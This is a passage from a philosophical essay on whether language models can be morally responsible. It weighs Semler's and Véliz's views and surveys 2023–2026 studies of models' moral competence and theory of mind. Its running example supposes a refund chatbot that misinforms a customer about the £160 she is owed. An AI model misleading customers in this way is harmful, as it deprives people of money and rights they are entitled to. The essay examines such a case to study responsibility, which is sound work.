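The first is action. Like List, Semler takes this to require beliefs, desires and intentions that cause what the agent does. One of her examples is Kaitlyn, who believes that Switzerland is a country and relies on this belief when she takes her passport to Zurich, although holding the belief doesn't feel like anything. Another is Thea, who wants a marker so that she can write on a whiteboard, and that desire need not come with a feeling either. This is the easiest part of Semler's case to defend, because the most popular theories of belief don't mention experience, and among theories of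 desire only those based on pleasure do. (Someone who thinks, as Keshet does, that a language model's states have only derived meaning will reject it on other grounds.)

Semler holds that having a concept, including a moral one, means being able to use it correctly, even in new cases. Her robot could know that people in pain want it to stop, that causing pain is bad and that pain changes how people act. It would lack only the knowledge of how pain feels. Rodogno objects that moral wrongness is like colour. In Rodogno's example, a blind woman has a device that tells her the frequency of the light from whatever she touches. She could draw most of the conclusions about colour that sighted people draw, but on this view she would not grasp how colours are connected with moods, because that connection depends on what the colours look like. Semler answers that the woman could learn that blue calms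 people, and even why, and that it would be strange to say she had no concept of red.

Semler seems right about the blind woman, but she learned her colour words from people who can see. The example therefore supports the more modest claim that a machine without feelings could have moral concepts if beings with feelings taught it. Language models would meet that condition, since they learn from human writing.

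The third capacity is responsiveness to moral reasons, which for Semler, much as for Fischer and Ravizza, combines recognising reasons with acting on them. In her example, Aleks's only quick path home would involve injuring a bystander, and he counts the injury as a reason to take a longer one. Véliz holds that an agent changes course for a reason only if it can feel moved by that reason. Semler replies that feelings often play this role in humans but aren't essential. People can act on a reason that stirs no feeling in them, and feelings such as fear and self-interest often mislead them. If we learned that someone had made a long series of sensible moral decisions without being influenced by feelings, we wouldn't conclude that she had been unresponsive to the reasons.

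This is persuasive about single decisions, but whether it extends to an agent that has never felt anything depends on why that agent would care about the bystander. Semler says it could simply desire that other people do well, and adds that most philosophers reject psychological egoism, the view that people only ever act for their own benefit. But Véliz's argument doesn't depend on egoism. A follower of Hume can accept that a father who sits up all night with a sick child isn't trying to make himself feel good, and still say that he wouldn't do it if he felt nothing for the child. Semler relies on a theory that defines a desire by its role in combining with beliefs to produce action. If that theory is correct, the robot's concern for the bystander is real as long as it plays that role, but if desiring something also involves feeling drawn to it, the robot has no concern for anyone.

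Moral understanding is the hardest of the four to defend. Someone can look up the right answer in a moral rulebook without seeing why it is right, so Semler needs an account of what understanding adds. She uses Hills's list of the abilities a person needs to understand why something is wrong. The person must be able to follow someone else's explanation and give one in her own words. She must also be able to conclude from the reasons that an act is wrong, to supply the reasons when told that it is wrong, and to do both in similar but not identical cases. None of these abilities requires feeling anything. A robot that understood why the shop owes £160 for the coffee machine could work out how much the shop owes for a kettle that leaked after a fortnight, and explain why.

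Semler also points out that people constantly understand things they have not experienced. A person who has never been a refugee can see that being one matters morally. People can see that making an octopus suffer is wrong without having any idea what its suffering is like. But everyone in these examples has felt *something*, which is all Véliz requires. Semler concedes this point. Nothing that exists has moral understanding without consciousness, so her claim that it is possible is partly speculative. She asks her opponents to explain why knowing that pain is bad would not be enough, and how having felt pain helps anyone understand the rest of morality.

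Her opponents have a partial answer. A robot that has never felt anything can say that pain is bad because people try to avoid it, but that doesn't distinguish pain from taxes, which people also try to avoid. Pain differs in how it feels, which the robot has to take on trust. This answer covers only the reasons that depend on how something feels. The robot might not fully understand why it matters that the coffee machine gives people electric shocks, but still understand why it is wrong to lie to a customer about what the shop owes her. If so, it could be responsible for the lie.

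### Corporations

People already blame corporations, which have no feelings of their own. If a shop's board decides to push vouchers on customers who are owed refunds, those customers will blame the shop, and they may go on blaming it after every director has left. Semler notes that theories of group agency, including the one List developed with Philip Pettit, often treat corporations as moral agents without treating them as conscious. If those theories are right, a moral agent need not have felt pain.

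The natural reply is that the people in the shop have. Semler mentions this reply, and Bernáth finds it intuitively plausible that a group can be responsible only because its members are conscious. The directors know what it is like to be short of money, and any understanding the shop has of the customer's loss comes through them.

This reply saves the consciousness requirement by changing it so that the agent itself need not be conscious, as long as conscious beings take part in its decisions. The chatbot still fails the requirement, because the people with feelings who wrote the text it learned from took no part in deciding what to tell the customer. A harder case would be a company that replaced its staff with software, and then its directors, while still selling coffee machines and refusing refunds under the same policy. Anyone who thinks the members did the understanding has to say that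 the company stopped being a moral agent at some point, even if its customers noticed no change. That isn't absurd, since a customer who found out would probably start looking for the owners. Corporations are therefore weaker evidence against the requirement than they first appear, and Semler doesn't rely on them, leaving open whether they are moral agents at all.

### The Extension Argument

Bernáth's main target is an argument from consequences, which he calls the Extension Argument and finds in full in the work of Dennett and Hage. It has four premises:

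1. Highly developed unconscious machines and adult humans don't differ in any way that matters to moral responsibility.
2. If they don't, we should decide whether to hold either of them responsible by looking at the overall results of doing so.
3. It could turn out that holding unconscious machines responsible has good results overall.
4. If holding beings of some type responsible has good results overall, then beings of that type *are* responsible.

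If these premises are true, unconscious machines could be morally responsible. Hage supports the first premise by arguing that physical events have only physical causes, so feelings as such make no difference to what anyone does. Most of the rest of the argument comes from Dennett, who thinks that holding people responsible is worthwhile because it makes them behave better, and that nobody would have reason to care about a kind of responsibility with no social benefits.

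Bernáth objects to the fourth premise on the grounds that being responsible is different from being someone whom it is useful to hold responsible. People who ask whether the clerk is responsible want to know what happened at the time or earlier, not what will happen if somebody blames him. Bernáth also sees a tension between the premises, because Hage uses science to overrule the strong and widely shared moral intuition that consciousness matters to responsibility, but then relies on the more disputed intuition that good results can make someone responsible.

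Bernáth also objects to the science. Because physical explanations succeed without mentioning feelings, Hage infers that feelings have no effects. Bernáth argues that the same reasoning would show that there are no feelings. A defender of the argument could reply that we know from our own experience that feelings exist, but we also learn from experience that when we hit a finger with a hammer, the pain is one cause of our pulling the hand away. A defender who instead denied that feelings exist would find it hard to say what makes some results better than others. As for the third premise, Bernáth doubts that anyone could find out what such a large change in moral practice would lead to, since philosophers still disagree about whether holding *humans* responsible does more good than harm.

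The objection to the fourth premise is enough to defeat the argument, but it doesn't affect Semler's case, because she argues from what an agent can do, not from the benefits of blaming it. The failure of this one argument also doesn't show that machines can't be responsible. To show that, Bernáth has to rely on his own claims about blame and moral reasons. His objection is also a problem for Véliz, who warns that if people treat algorithms as moral agents, the humans who designed and deployed them will escape blame. That risk is a good reason to be careful about what companies say about their products, but if Bernáth's objection is right, the consequences of treating a system as responsible can't show whether it is.

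### Acting on moral reasons without deserving blame

If Semler is right about moral reasons and Himma is right about punishment, a system could refuse to lie to customers because lying is wrong, yet not be a fitting target of blame when it does lie, because it can't suffer or feel guilty. Véliz and the standard conception of moral agency both rule this out by definition. But Behdadi and Munthe (2020), in *A Normative Approach to Artificial Moral Agency*, report that many participants in the debate treat moral agency as necessary but not sufficient for responsibility, which leaves room for such a system. Anderson and Anderson, for example, hold that a machine can do the right thing, and justify it by citing an acceptable principle, without being morally responsible for it.

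Whether a system without consciousness can be blamed depends largely on what blame includes. A customer who blames a clerk for cheating her thinks that he did wrong and knew better. She may also demand that he explain himself and return the money, and she may be angry and want him to feel bad. She could reasonably judge a system that acts on moral reasons but feels nothing in the same way, and make similar demands of it, because it could have given the right answer and it can explain and correct the wrong one. Wanting it to feel bad would be pointless. In Shoemaker's terms, the system would be answerable, but without empathy it might not be accountable. Semler accepts that some responses would be out of place, such as praise meant to make the system happy, but she thinks it could still deserve praise for helping someone because that was the right thing to do. She also expects defenders of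 theories that put emotions at the centre of responsibility, including Strawson's and Shoemaker's, to resist her conclusion.

Semler (2025), in *Moral Agents Unlike Us*, asks what place such systems should have if somebody manages to build them. She argues that there is sometimes a reason to prefer a conscious moral agent to a non-conscious one as the maker of a moral decision. She calls the view that there is never such a reason Indifference. Its supporters can point out that a hospital has no reason to prefer one of two equally competent human doctors, and that preferring a human to an equally competent machine can look like prejudice in favour of one's own species. Semler replies that many decisions call for more than moral agency. She says that humans, unlike the machines, are moral patients and feel their emotions, while the machines have at most something that works or looks like an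 emotion. She thinks these differences matter in relationships and in some forms of responsibility, even where the human is no better at making the decision.

An apology shows how this might work. If the clerk apologises to the customer, part of what she gets is his regret. The chatbot could admit the error, explain why it was wrong and send her the £160, but she still wouldn't get that. A shop that had wronged someone badly would therefore have a reason to send a person to apologise, however good its software was. The difference in moral status also affects false accusations. Blaming a clerk for something he didn't do wrongs him. If the chatbot is a moral agent but not a moral patient, a false accusation can't wrong it, although it could wrong other people by hiding what they did or failed to do. This assumes that only conscious beings are moral patients, which some philosophers deny, as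 Semler notes in her earlier paper.

### Which practices should include machines?

Behdadi and Munthe think the debate about whether machines can be moral agents overstates the importance of consciousness. Philosophers mostly demand it for the sake of something else, such as rationality or independence, which one can understand as dispositions to behave in certain ways. Behdadi and Munthe also found that people in the debate use "moral agent" in so many ways that many of them aren't really disagreeing. They want philosophers to ask how far, and in what ways, machines *should* take part in human practices that normally assume moral agency and responsibility, instead of asking what conditions a moral agent must meet and whether machines can meet them.

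The refund chatbot raises several separate questions, including whether it should decide claims on its own, whether it should have to give customers its reasons, and whether customers should direct their complaints to it or only to a person. Behdadi and Munthe would answer such questions by considering the value of the task, the harm the machine might do and the wider effects on society. The answers could differ between practices and could change as a machine develops, much as people give children more responsibility as they grow up. Behdadi and Munthe would also rather treat some machines as moral agents by mistake than exclude any that are moral agents.

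Véliz finds it unsatisfying to set aside the question of whether machines are truly moral agents, because people ask it for practical reasons. If the chatbot isn't a moral agent, somebody else has to take responsibility for what it does. Including machines is therefore riskier than Behdadi and Munthe suggest, since a shop could direct complaints to its chatbot so that no employee had to answer them.

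Behdadi and Munthe acknowledge a further difficulty, which they call the demarcation problem. A rule that excludes machines from a practice may also exclude some humans who belong in it, and a rule that includes all those humans may let in machines for no good reason. If the test for taking part in blame is the ability to feel guilt, some adults will fail it. If the test is being able to explain an action and correct it, a chatbot may pass while a person with a severe intellectual disability does not. They say they don't know how serious this problem is.

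Their approach also has trouble with blame. A shop can compare costs and benefits to decide whether its chatbot should handle claims. But many people think that blame is fair only if its target deserves it, and Behdadi and Munthe recognise that anyone who assigns responsibility on purely practical grounds would need to argue against such views. Without that argument, a customer deciding whether to blame the chatbot still has to ask whether something that feels nothing can deserve blame.

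## Do language models understand moral reasons?

The knowledge condition would excuse the refund chatbot if it neither knew nor should have known that its false answer wronged the customer. Good answers in other conversations don't prove that it knows such things, because it may only have learned suitable replies from its training text.

### Performance and competence

*A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (Haas and colleagues, Nature, 2026) distinguishes moral performance, the ability to produce morally appropriate outputs, from moral competence, the ability to produce them because of the morally relevant considerations. "You can perform well but not understand," Joshua May, a philosopher and co-author, told UAB Reporter (2026), his university's news site. He doesn't think current AI systems are morally competent, though he thinks future ones might be.

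Suppose a customer tells a chatbot that her coffee machine broke after three weeks and that she is desperate for the £180 because her rent is due. The chatbot refunds her. The refund is right because the machine was faulty and she claimed within thirty days, but the chatbot may have paid because she sounded desperate. This one conversation can't show which reason led to the refund. A tester could repeat it with a calm customer whose machine is faulty, and then with a desperate customer returning a working machine she no longer wants. If the chatbot offers the calm customer a voucher and refunds the desperate one, it made the right decision about the original claim for the wrong reason.

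Haas and colleagues name three obstacles to measuring moral competence. The first is the facsimile problem: a model may imitate moral reasoning without having any stable commitments behind it. Models' training data already includes the standard test questions and commentary on them. Their answers are also brittle. In one case, models gave opposite answers to identical questions depending on whether they had to write a short reply or pick from multiple choices. The second obstacle is that morality has many dimensions. Lying to your spouse is usually wrong but usually fine if it protects a surprise party, while the day of the week makes no difference, so a test has to check whether a model can tell relevant details from irrelevant ones. The third obstacle is that moral norms differ between cultures. Haas and colleagues suggest that addressing this may take a global effort to develop tests for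 particular cultures.

The paper calls for both adversarial and confirmatory tests. An adversarial test uses questions that the model can't have seen and would get wrong by guessing what the questioner wants to hear. One of the paper's examples describes a situation unlikely to have come up often online, involving artificial insemination and a father who becomes his own half-brother. Changing details within a question can serve both purposes. Moving the lie from Monday to Tuesday tests whether an irrelevant change misleads the model, while adding the surprise party tests whether its verdict changes when it should. A model that passed would show part of what Semler requires for moral understanding, the ability to handle cases that are similar but not identical.

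### Why agreement with people is weak evidence

Most researchers have tested whether language models reach accepted moral verdicts, which is easier than understanding moral reasons. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) surveys 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluate the moral competence of language models. Of these, 52 compared the models' verdicts with a reference standard, such as the judgments of paid online workers or experts. Only 28 checked whether a model was consistent across similar cases or repeated questions.

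Matching people's moral verdicts is a different skill from reasoning well about morality. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026) illustrate this with mathematics in *Discerning What Matters*. A system that perfectly predicted how people answer maths questions would reproduce their mistakes, including the common belief that dividing a number always makes it smaller.

There may also be no correct verdict for a model to match. Snoswell and colleagues point out that reasonable people disagree about most complicated moral questions, and that different ways of combining their judgments give different results, some of them incoherent. Suppose three managers at a shop have to decide whether to pay a claim for a faulty machine. They should pay only if the machine was faulty and the claim was made in time. The first manager thinks both are true and would pay. The second thinks the machine was faulty but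 the claim was late, and the third thinks the claim was in time but the machine was fine, so both would refuse. The majority view is then that the machine was faulty, that the claim was in time, and that the shop shouldn't pay, so a model that matched the majority on every question would contradict itself.

Snoswell and colleagues would rather ask whether a model is reasonable. Its verdicts should fall within an acceptable range, it should be able to justify them, it should treat morally similar cases consistently, and it should make only reasonable mistakes that people can anticipate. The justification must also be the model's actual reason for its verdict, but none of the 69 papers investigated whether it is. A 2025 study described in MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence* gives some reason to doubt this. It tested more than 50 models on 640 versions of the trolley problem, in which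 someone must decide whether to sacrifice one person to save others. The models appealed more to duties when they reasoned before answering, and more to consequences when they explained an answer afterwards.

### Noticing what matters

Snoswell and colleagues object most strongly that nearly all the tests use tidy stories in which the researchers have already picked out the morally relevant facts. A real customer may mention the electric shocks halfway through a long message about her kitchen. Kilov and colleagues tested whether models can find such facts for themselves. This ability matters a great deal for the knowledge condition, because even its less demanding versions require the agent to notice what makes the action wrong.

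Researchers gave twelve short stories to six models from 2024 and early 2025. The task for each story was to list the morally relevant features, explain how important each one was and why, reach a conclusion, and identify what other information would help. Twenty-two members of the public did the same task, and the researchers kept the best human answer to each story. Another 590 people then compared the answers in pairs.

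The stories in this experiment came from published collections. For a second experiment, the researchers took twelve stories from an unpublished database. GPT-4o rewrote them to remove morally loaded language, and the new versions mixed the relevant features with irrelevant details. Professional philosophers also answered, and 586 new judges compared the answers. The table gives each model's score for identifying the relevant features, with the public's score set to zero.

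| Model | Published stories | New stories |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | +0.33 | no significant difference |
| o1 | +0.24 | no significant difference |
| DeepSeek V3 | +0.17 | −0.14 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | +0.14 | −0.35 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | no significant difference | −0.21 |
| Llama 3.3 | no significant difference | no significant difference |

The scores are log-odds: a judge prefers the answer of a model with score β to the public's with probability 1/(1 + e^(−β)). Judges would therefore prefer GPT-4o's answer (+0.33) in about 58% of comparisons and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's (−0.35) in about 41%. On the new stories, Claude and Gemini were also significantly worse than the public at weighing the features. No model differed significantly from the public at giving reasons or reaching a conclusion, and Gemini was better at saying what information was missing.

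Kilov and colleagues conclude that standard tests may overestimate models by doing the hardest part for them. That seems likely, but the second experiment changed several things at once. The models may have done worse because the stories were new to them, because the loaded words had been removed, or because the extra details distracted them. GPT-4o may have had an advantage on stories it had rewritten itself. The judges rated the philosophers no higher than the public on any measure, so either training in moral philosophy doesn't help with these stories or the judges couldn't recognise good moral reasoning.

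### Amplified biases

A model can also identify the relevant facts but base its answer on something else. In a 2025 paper in PNAS, Cheung, Maier and Lieder compared models with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 realistic dilemmas. The models either gave advice or answered as if they were study participants. The models in the preprint, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, are GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude 3.

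The models were more altruistic than the people when self-interest conflicted with the common good. When breaking a moral rule would bring about more good, they were also more inclined than the people to do nothing, a tendency called *omission bias*.

A second study, with 490 participants, confirmed this and found another bias. Every model except GPT-4o tended to answer "no", even when the researchers reworded the question so that "no" stood for the opposite action. The people in the study didn't have this bias. If the clerk asks, "Should I tell her she's owed a refund?", a model with this bias would tend to advise him not to tell the customer, but if he asks, "Should I keep quiet about the refund?", it would tend to advise him to tell her.

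Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that the moral judgments of models of that period could change when the two options were labelled "(A)" and "(B)" instead of "Case 1" and "Case 2".

### Models released in 2026

All these models are now old. The most optimistic evidence about newer ones comes from Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Lazar also worked on the two more sceptical papers, *Beyond Verdicts* and *Discerning What Matters*). They re-examined MoReBench, a set of dilemmas for which philosophers had listed the points a good analysis should cover. When models write an analysis, they typically cover 60–75% of these points. Zhu and Lazar thought this test was unfair, since nobody puts every relevant consideration into one essay, so they asked the models to list the points instead, as the philosophers had.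 On 100 dilemmas, lists by Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, both released in 2026, covered 89% and 88% of the philosophers' points, compared with 71% and 68% for their essays.

They also found that 44% of the philosophers' criteria broke the benchmark's rule against tying a criterion to one line of argument. After GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrote those criteria, the average essay score rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

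This is good evidence that current models can list what matters in a dilemma when asked, but weaker evidence of understanding. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, captured 86% of the philosophers' points, more than the far stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the task may mostly measure how many moral considerations a model has read about. More general criteria are also easier to satisfy, and no philosophers wrote essays for comparison. Zhu and Lazar accept that models may still fail in messier situations, and that their results don't show whether models judge for the right reasons.

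*Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) reports that adding irrelevant text or pictures could shift models' moral judgments by over 30%.

*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans, September 2026) is the most thorough test of consistency. It reports what nine frontier models did when they had to act in three scenarios. In the first, the model is a technical-support agent whose employer wants it to flag customers on unsuitable plans. A confused elderly customer has already turned down an upgrade because of the cost, and the agent must decide whether to recommend the upgrade as a sale. In the second, the model can stop a chemical leak or wait for the lawyers. In the third, it can answer a question about a financial service's data policy or just send a link.

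Because both options are defensible, Libert and colleagues grade the model on whether its choice stays the same when nothing relevant changes, not on the choice itself. They write each scenario in five wordings and at five levels of stakes, and run each combination 100 times. In one scenario, for example, an upgrade costs anything from a trivial fee to half the customer's monthly pension. The model's choice may change once as the stakes rise, but it shouldn't switch back and forth. In further versions, extra information makes one option better for everyone and clearly permitted, and the model should choose that option.

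Some variation between wordings is due to chance, so Libert and colleagues subtract it. If p̄ is the average rate at which the model recommends the upgrade and s² is the variance of that rate across the five wordings, the part due to wording is

s² − p̄(1 − p̄)/100,

or zero if this comes out negative. Suppose a model recommends the upgrade in 90% of runs with four of the wordings and in 10% with the fifth. Then p̄ is 0.74 and s² is 0.128. Chance accounts for only about 0.002, and wording for the other 0.126.

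None of the nine models was coherent across all three scenarios, and doing well in one scenario didn't predict doing well in another. In the worst case, changing only the wording took a model from almost never choosing an action to almost always choosing it, a shift of 99 percentage points.

So models were still sensitive to wording in 2026. It is less clear whether newer models are better at noticing relevant facts among irrelevant ones, or still lean towards "no", because neither Zhu and Lazar nor Libert and colleagues repeated those tests.

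The two papers are compatible because one concerns what models can say about a dilemma and the other concerns what they do in one. Snoswell and colleagues also distinguish understanding moral reasons from acting on them, and they think models are much better at understanding them. If the refund chatbot can explain, when asked, why it is wrong to misinform a customer about her rights, ignorance of that point is a poor excuse for misinforming her. The chatbot may instead resemble the weak-willed clerk, or the babysitter who forgot about the allergy, whose blameworthiness philosophers dispute.

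### People are inconsistent too

One objection is that people also reason badly about morality, and nobody concludes that they can't be blamed. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) lists several things that shift people's verdicts, including how someone frames the outcome and how emotionally striking the case is. People's general values also predict their judgments poorly. In a 2024 study that MINT Lab describes, the values people endorsed explained only 17–38% of the variation in their verdicts on particular cases, compared with 1–10% for GPT-4 and Claude 2.1.

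Inconsistency alone therefore doesn't excuse anyone. Suppose the clerk is readier to pay charming customers. He is still to blame when he turns away a rude customer with a valid claim. He pays most of the obviously valid claims, charm is a familiar temptation, and he would see the problem if a colleague showed him two identical claims he had treated differently.

Now suppose that after a head injury he approves a claim when it is labeled "Case 1" and rejects the same claim when it is labeled "(A)". He does this even with obvious claims and can't see anything wrong when his colleague puts the two forms side by side, so hardly anyone would blame him.

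The injured clerk is excused because he fails in easy cases, for no reason connected with anything he cares about, and can't correct himself when someone points out the mistake. He also lacks the intelligible pattern of responses to reasons that Fischer and Ravizza require. These differences, rather than any particular error rate, separate him from the other clerk. If he has this trouble only with refund forms, he has an excuse for his decisions about refunds, but if he has it with everything, he is exempt from blame altogether.

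Some of the models' failures look like those of the charmed clerk. Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost 59% of comparisons to the best answer from the public, but an ordinary person could easily be that imperceptive. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* notes that omission bias is common in people. A person with more of it than most would be overcautious but still capable of responsibility.

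The bias towards "no" and the effect of changing labels are much more like the injury. So are Libert and colleagues' results, though their main scenarios are deliberately hard cases, and almost anything may sway someone torn between two defensible options. But a person who was really torn would waver under every wording, instead of nearly always choosing one option under one wording and the other option under another.

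The other reservation is that no people took the same test. A model starts each run with no memory of the last, but a person who reads five versions of a story will remember what she said about the first, so some of people's apparent consistency may come from memory. To compare them fairly, researchers would have to give each wording to a different group of people. They could also show a model two of its own conflicting decisions and see whether it recognises that only the wording differed, since the two clerks would respond differently to that test.

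Since a model can be coherent in one scenario and not in another, any excuse has to be specific to the task. If the refund chatbot handled obvious claims correctly however they were worded, its erratic decisions about chemical leaks would not excuse it for lying about a refund, just as a nurse's bad judgment about her taxes doesn't excuse her for giving the wrong medicine. If its answer to an obvious claim depended on the customer's wording, it would be in the same position as the injured clerk, at least when handling refunds.

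## Do language models understand what other people think?

A clerk who knows that it is wrong to mislead customers may still fail to notice that he has misled one. To notice, he has to work out that the customer now believes she has no claim. The refund chatbot would need the same ability, called theory of mind, before anyone could say it knew how its message had affected her. For several years, researchers have tested language models for this ability using the false-belief stories that psychologists use with children.

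### Early successes and small alterations

The psychologist Michal Kosinski gave 40 false-belief tasks to 11 models in *Evaluating large language models in theory of mind tasks*, which circulated from early 2023 and appeared in a journal in 2024. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (2025) describes the two kinds of task he used. In one, an object moves while a character is away, as in the Sally-Anne story. In the other, a container's label doesn't match its contents. An early version put the best models level with nine-year-old children, while the published version put GPT-4 about level with six-year-olds. Kosinski suggested that theory of mind may have emerged spontaneously in these models.

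In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, Ullman (2023) replied to Kosinski by changing small details of his stories. In one of them, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". She can't see inside, so she should think that the bag holds chocolate, and GPT-3.5 completed the story that way. Ullman then made the bag transparent, so that Sam could see the popcorn, but GPT-3.5 still predicted that she would think the bag held chocolate. This is the mistake we would expect if the model had only learned how stories about mislabelled bags usually go, rather than working out Sam's belief from what she could see.

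Another explanation is that the model knew too little about transparent bags. In *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024) altered the transparent-container story in small steps to find which inference the models missed. Their results suggest that models often failed because they didn't infer that someone who sees a transparent container will recognise what is in it. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, adds that a model trained only on text has never seen a transparent bag. This only partly excuses the failures, because knowing what people learn by looking is a large part of knowing what they think.

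*Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (Strachan et al., 2024) compared people and models on a wider set of tests. GPT-4 matched people on false beliefs and did better than them on irony and hints. It did much worse on faux pas, where someone says something awkward without realising it. In a typical story, Sarah spills coffee on a dress and tells her friend Helen that she was going to wear it to Helen's surprise party. The test-taker has to say whether Sarah remembered that the party was a surprise.

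*Applied Theory of Mind and Large Language Models* (Holl-Etten, Schnaderbeck and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-4 scored about 60%, and people about 90%, on stories in which a speaker unintentionally says something offensive. GPT-4 tended to notice that the remark could offend, but not to conclude that the speaker had forgotten or didn't know something. When Holl-Etten and colleagues gave GPT-4 an adult version of the test in November 2023, it came close to human accuracy, though across their three tests it hedged up to 42% of its answers with words like "maybe". Both studies used GPT-4, so the different results are probably partly due to the stories, the prompts and the scoring.

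### Broader tests of newer models

The classic tests have become almost too easy for newer models. In *CogToM*, Tong, Yue and colleagues (2026) assembled more than 8,000 multiple-choice questions in Chinese and English, covering 46 kinds of task, most of them adapted from psychology. They tested 22 models released since July 2023. Llama 2 models, the oldest, got about half of the questions right, while GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-Max, both from late 2025, got more than 80%. On the kinds of task that earlier benchmarks had included, the models' average accuracy on most questions was 90–100%.

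The models did best on emotions, desires and indirect speech. They did worst on perception, such as working out what a scene looks like from where someone else is standing. Accuracy on the perception tasks was typically about 20%, which is worse than guessing among four options, although the human annotators always agreed on the answer. GPT-5.1 scored 96% on questions about people hiding their feelings, but only 62% on the See-Know task, which children master earlier. That task tests whether a model understands that people come to know things by seeing them. The pattern was extreme in Qwen-7B-Chat, an older and much smaller model. Of six tasks, it scored 5% on the one children pass earliest and 71% on the one they pass latest.

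Tong and colleagues infer that the models imitate theory of mind using patterns in language, instead of building it from perception as children do. That would fit the transparent bag result, since people often write about hidden feelings but rarely write that someone who looks into a bag knows what is in it. But the models had to answer with a single letter, without reasoning first, which is a serious handicap when the task is to picture a room from the other side. The models also took text versions of tests that children take with pictures and objects. GPT-5.1 may have had an advantage, because it wrote many of the questions, and the researchers revised or discarded questions on which annotators disagreed with its answers.

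The See-Know task is simple, but it matters for the refund chatbot. Whether the customer knows about the thirty days depends on whether she has seen the policy, and a chatbot with the policy in its own instructions could easily overlook that she doesn't know about it.

### Inferring a belief and using it

Even a model that correctly infers what someone knows may then ignore it. For *SimpleToM*, Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) wrote 1,147 two-sentence stories with the help of language models and had people check them. In one, a can of Pringles contains mouldy crisps, and Mary picks it up in the supermarket and walks to the cashier. The researchers asked models three questions about each story, in this case whether Mary is aware of the mould, whether she will pay for the crisps or report the mould, and, if she pays, whether that was reasonable. The stories avoid words such as "sees" and "thinks",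 which might tip a model off that the test is about beliefs.

Each question has two possible answers, so guessing would score 50%. An updated version of the paper includes GPT-5, which came out in August 2025.

| Model | What the person knows | What the person will do | Whether it was reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |
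| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |

A score of 15% on a two-way question can't be due to guessing. GPT-4o had just correctly answered a separate question by saying that Mary didn't know about the mould, but it nearly always judged her as though she did. The wording may be part of the problem, because "Was that reasonable?" could mean "Is it a good idea to buy mouldy crisps?" But the wording can't explain the results in the middle column, because the second question only asks what Mary will do.

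Telling the models to think step by step helped less than one might expect. In another story, a neighbour sees Emily carrying a toolbox towards the community garden, with a venomous snake hidden inside. When asked what the neighbour would do, GPT-4o answered as if he also knew about the snake. It reasoned that the toolbox contained a dangerous snake and that the neighbour would put safety first, so he would keep his distance and alert animal control.

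Reminding a model of its own answer about what the person knew worked better. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then predicted behaviour correctly 96.9% of the time and judged it correctly 84.1% of the time. GPT-4o also improved, but still got only 42.2% of the judgments right. So these models often had the relevant fact available but didn't use it unless reminded. Similarly, the refund chatbot might answer "no" when asked whether the customer has read the policy, and still write to her as if she had.

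Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024) draw a related distinction in *Position: Theory of Mind Benchmarks are Broken for Large Language Models*. A system has *literal* theory of mind if it can correctly predict what others think or do, and *functional* theory of mind if it can adapt its own behaviour to them. Suppose a model plays rock-paper-scissors against someone who always plays rock. If it predicts rock every time but keeps playing scissors, it has literal but not functional theory of mind. They had models play simple games against very simple partners, and found that a model could be good at predicting its partner and poor at responding to it, or the other way round. On their definitions, all three SimpleToM questions test literal theory of mind, because the model only has to describe or judge someone else. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a survey from October 2026, still treats this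 "knowing-doing gap" as one of the main criticisms of existing tests.

Functional tests make a model do something that depends on another mind, such as changing someone's beliefs or coordinating with a partner. In July 2026, Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues at Google published *Beyond Sally-Anne*, which tests coordination using Schelling points. These are choices that people converge on without communicating because each expects the other to pick them. For example, two strangers who have to meet in a city without arranging a place may both go to the main railway station.

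In their game, two copies of a model each receive a profession and the same four words. They win if they choose the same word. Suppose one is a tailor, the other is a surgeon, and the words are "bicycle", "scalpel", "fabric" and "stitches". What they should choose depends on who knows what:

- If both know the other's profession, the best choice is "stitches", which suits both of them.
- If the tailor knows about the surgeon but the surgeon knows nothing about the tailor, both should choose "scalpel". The surgeon has no reason to think of fabric, and the tailor has to allow for that.
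- If neither knows the other's profession, both should ignore their own and choose "bicycle", the common word that has nothing to do with either.

The instructions also tell each player what the other one knows. Rocca and colleagues ran ten such scenarios with 14 models. Gemini 3.1 Pro made the expected choice nearly every time in the first two conditions. Most of the other models did so in only 20–30% of games in the second condition, usually because the better-informed player didn't account for what its partner didn't know. When neither player knew anything about the other, most models succeeded in 10–30% of games if the prompt told them to think about what the other player knew, and hardly ever if it didn't. Even Gemini 3.1 Pro did poorly without that instruction. Players mostly failed by choosing the word that suited their own profession, a mistake much like GPT-4o's about the snake.

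Gemini 3.1 Pro's success is some of the best evidence that a current model can act on what someone else knows, because the game doesn't resemble a familiar story. The comparison with other models is less fair, because Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote the scenarios and was the only large frontier model tested. Most of the others were small models that anyone can download.

The scoring in the third condition can also count clever reasoning about another person as a failure. For example, a tailor who sees "scalpel" on the list might guess that the other player is a surgeon and choose "stitches". Rocca and colleagues describe the study as a pilot and plan to test people, who may not find "bicycle" obvious either.

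### Is there a theory behind the answers?

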